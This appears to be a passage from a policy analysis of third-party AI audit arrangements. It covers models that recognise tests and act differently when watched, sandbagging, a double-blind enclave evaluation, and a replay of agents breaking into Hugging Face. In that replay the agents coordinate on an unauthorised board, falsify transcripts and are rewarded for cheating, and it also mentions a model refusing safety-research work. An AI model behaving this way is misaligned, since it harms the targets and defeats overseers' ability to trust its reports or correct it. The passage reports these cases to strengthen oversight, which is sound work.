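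Because the faults in these experiments are planted, they can be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that a behaviour added by brief training may leave unusually clear traces, so a natural one could be harder to find. AISI's sandbagging models may have been unrealistically difficult to detect, because researchers trained them directly to underperform and they did not have to reason about it in writing. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) concludes that it is unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours will help with natural ones.

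### When a model recognises a test

Apollo Research also argues for deeper access because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), which Apollo wrote with AVERI, argues that evaluators must now assume this affects every black-box result. Both organisations want evaluators to have more access, but they support the argument with experiments.

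The best of these tests used o3. The model's rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when researchers removed remarks about being tested from its written reasoning, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such remarks. Evaluators with standard black-box access cannot run this test because they cannot edit the reasoning.

Reading a model's reasoning may not be enough either. Anthropic found signs of unspoken test recognition in the activations of its Mythos Preview model at a rate of 6.5%, while the model mentioned such recognition only 0.8% of the time. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified tests less often (72%) but disclosed this more often (11%).

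Apollo asks for raw reasoning, fine-tuning, activations and versions of the model with fewer safeguards. If a developer can suppress a model's ability to recognise tests, Apollo wants outside evaluators to be able to do the same. Anthropic suppressed test recognition in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview and saw some increase in certain kinds of misbehaviour. Such a developer would find Apollo's request hard to refuse on practical grounds, since it has already built the tool and could run it for the evaluator on its own computers.

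Some evidence suggests that evaluators can still find problems with narrower access. The o3 figures suggest that an ordinary test would still have detected covert action, though it would have understated the rate by almost half. Evaluators may also be able to make their tests more realistic without seeing a model's internals. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) starts its tests from publicly available real coding sessions, because invented scenarios often contain clues that they are tests. Anthropic took a similar approach with internal sessions when it tested Mythos 5. If this works well, evaluators will need realistic records more than activations. But the most realistic records of internal use belong to the developer, so evaluators would still have to ask for access.

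Apollo is right that a clean black-box result is no longer enough to show that a model is safe. Its case for giving auditors access to activations is weaker than its case for fine-tuning, because probes misled AISI's investigators and white-box tools often failed to help in AuditBench. A company that will grant only some of Apollo's requests should probably start with fine-tuning, editable reasoning and real session records.

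### Is it the same model?

A developer might, by accident or on purpose, supply one version of a model for evaluation and deploy another, which would make even a very good test of little use. An evaluator who can query both versions can check for this by asking each the same question many times and comparing the answers. Suppose the test version answers yes 50% of the time and the deployed version 60%. With 50 answers from each, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about a third of the time even if the models were identical, but with 400 answers from each, it would appear by chance only about once in 200 comparisons.

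A clear difference shows that the two systems behave differently, but not why. The developer may have substituted a different model or only added a safety filter. A match is less informative, because two models could agree on every question the evaluator asks and still differ on others. The evaluator must also be able to query the deployed version, which is easy for a model sold to the public but impossible for one used only inside the company, unless the developer allows it.

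### The questions Google could not see

In August, AVERI used a secure enclave to test Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, mainly to hide the test questions from Google. A developer that sees the questions may train on them, even by accident, and the model's next score will then mean little. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), Google states that it "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The enclave can also provide evidence about which software is running.

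*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how this works. The chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory and produces a signed fingerprint of the software it is running. Before sending anything, Google and AVERI each check that the fingerprint matches the software they agreed to. Google then sends the model's weights, and AVERI sends its questions. The enclave runs the test, returns the result to whoever the two sides chose, and shuts down.

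Google also wanted to keep some of its code secret, and AVERI needed to know that the secret code wouldn't copy its questions. The design lets a company hide parts of its code if those parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.

If the design works as intended, the questions and weights stay hidden and neither side can change the software unnoticed. This guarantee holds only if the chip's maker and the company that runs the computers do not collude. In the pilot, Google both owned the model and ran the computers, and its services signed and verified the fingerprint. Some of Google's code was too hard to adapt to the approved list, so AVERI agreed to proceed without inspecting all of it. Outsiders also could not rebuild every part of the operating system to check it. Half of the paper's 30 authors work at Google, but the paper discloses all these gaps.

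The enclave alone cannot show that Google loaded the model its customers use. To check that, AVERI would need to compare a fingerprint of the weights in the enclave with one from the public service, and the paper describes no such comparison. AVERI also had only black-box access, so the pilot made shallow testing more private but didn't meet Apollo's request to look inside the model. The added privacy is useful for an evaluator with secret questions about weapons or cyberattacks.

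The 2026 trial was still a big step from the previous one, because both sides had sensitive material to protect. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes a 2024 test with Anthropic and AISI that used only public material, including GPT-2, a model from 2019.

### Replaying the Hugging Face incident

Another test of an arrangement is whether its terms would have let an evaluator find a problem that investigators have already uncovered. One could apply this test to OpenAI's four November agreements by supposing they had been in force in July, when its agents broke into Hugging Face.

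Scope would have been the first obstacle. The break-in happened during a cybersecurity test, and METR's agreement covers one reinforcement learning run, so METR could have examined the break-in only if the test had been part of that run. Apollo is assessing whether models tried to work against their developers during internal use, but it is unknown whether a cybersecurity test counts as internal use, or whether OpenAI would have let Apollo study the unreleased model behind most of the agents.

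An evaluator with the right records could easily have spotted the behaviour. METR reports that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents launched in the test used the unauthorised message board. If there were 50,000 agents, a random sample of 100 transcripts would have had a 91% chance of including at least one from an agent that used the board. The coordination was also easy to see, as METR found that nine agents in a random sample of 30 had received assignments that originated with a single organising agent. The falsified transcripts would have been harder to find, because an evaluator needs other records to compare them with, and it is unknown whether the November assessors get any.

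The November terms are much better for tracing how the behaviour arose. MINT Research reports that OpenAI found complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the unreleased model, and wrote that "This behavior was subsequently reinforced". Apollo's first claim, on training incentives, now covers this question.

An assessor would probably not have learned of OpenAI's June decision to let the tests continue. None of the four assessments covers such decisions, and Apollo's contact with OpenAI staff starts with people OpenAI has selected. Transluce could not have published anything about the unreleased model, and Goodfire's findings go mainly to OpenAI.

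| Established fact | Could a November assessor have found it? | Could it have published it? |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board during a cybersecurity test, and about 700 attacked Hugging Face | Apollo: unknown. METR: only if the test was part of its chosen run | Apollo: the conclusion, yes, but OpenAI could redact confidential evidence. METR: exact terms unknown |
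| Agents had used such boards in training since May | METR: yes, if it happened in the chosen run. Apollo: unknown | As above |
| Training reinforced complex cheating | Apollo: probably, if OpenAI included the model and period. METR: only if it happened in the chosen run | Apollo: the conclusion, yes, but perhaps not the tasks, scoring or rates. METR: exact terms unknown |
| Agents falsified parts of their transcripts | Unknown | Apollo: the conclusion, yes, with possible redactions. METR: exact terms unknown |
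| Monitors of agents' reasoning did not run on the test | Unknown. OpenAI and METR have not agreed the scope of their planned monitoring assessment | Unknown |
| In June, staff advised that stopping the test was not required | Probably not | Apollo: only with OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence |

OpenAI's August terms let outsiders reconstruct the attack but not investigate its origins in training. The November terms do roughly the opposite, so an assessor who found that training had rewarded cheating might have no right to check what the same model later did in a test. A company can grant more access than its contracts require, as OpenAI did in August when it extended the investigators' visit, but an evaluator who doesn't yet know about a problem has little basis for asking for more.

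### Testing an arrangement before it fails

A replay can cover only incidents that someone has already discovered. To test an arrangement against unknown problems, a third party trusted by both sides could plant faults in a copy of the company's records and systems. It might add transcripts in which an agent hides an error, or switch off a monitor. The evaluator would not be told what the faults were and would work under its usual terms, including the same deadline and staff contacts.

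An evaluator that found all ten planted faults could still be missing up to about a quarter of similar ones, so the test would need repeating. It should also include clean material, because an evaluator that flags everything will find every fault, and AISI's investigators flagged all three honest models. The exercise would take staff time, but it would test the access terms as well as the evaluators. If the evaluators missed a fault because the company had refused them a log, both sides would know that the refusal was the reason.

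| Test | What would count as a pass | Has anyone run it on a real developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Planted faults | The evaluator finds nearly all the faults under its normal terms and rarely flags clean material | Not on a live audit arrangement, as far as is publicly known. Anthropic and AISI have run games on models built for research |
| Replay of a known incident | The terms would let an evaluator find and publish every important fact | Only on paper, as with the Hugging Face incident above |
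| Random sampling by the evaluator | The evaluator draws sessions from a complete list and can match them with a separate record | Partly. In August, investigators at OpenAI traced randomly chosen messages to transcripts, but OpenAI's own searches had selected the transcripts |
| Logs of refusals and redactions | The evaluator publishes the number and type of refused requests and redactions, and says whether they affected its conclusions | Partly. METR marked many redactions in its Hugging Face report. No complete public log is known |
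| Tracing findings to decisions | For each serious finding, a dated record shows who decided what, and the evaluator confirms that the fix works | Partly. AISI retested Claude after Anthropic worked on its refusals to help with safety research, and found fewer of them. METR and Redwood have not verified OpenAI's monitoring fixes |
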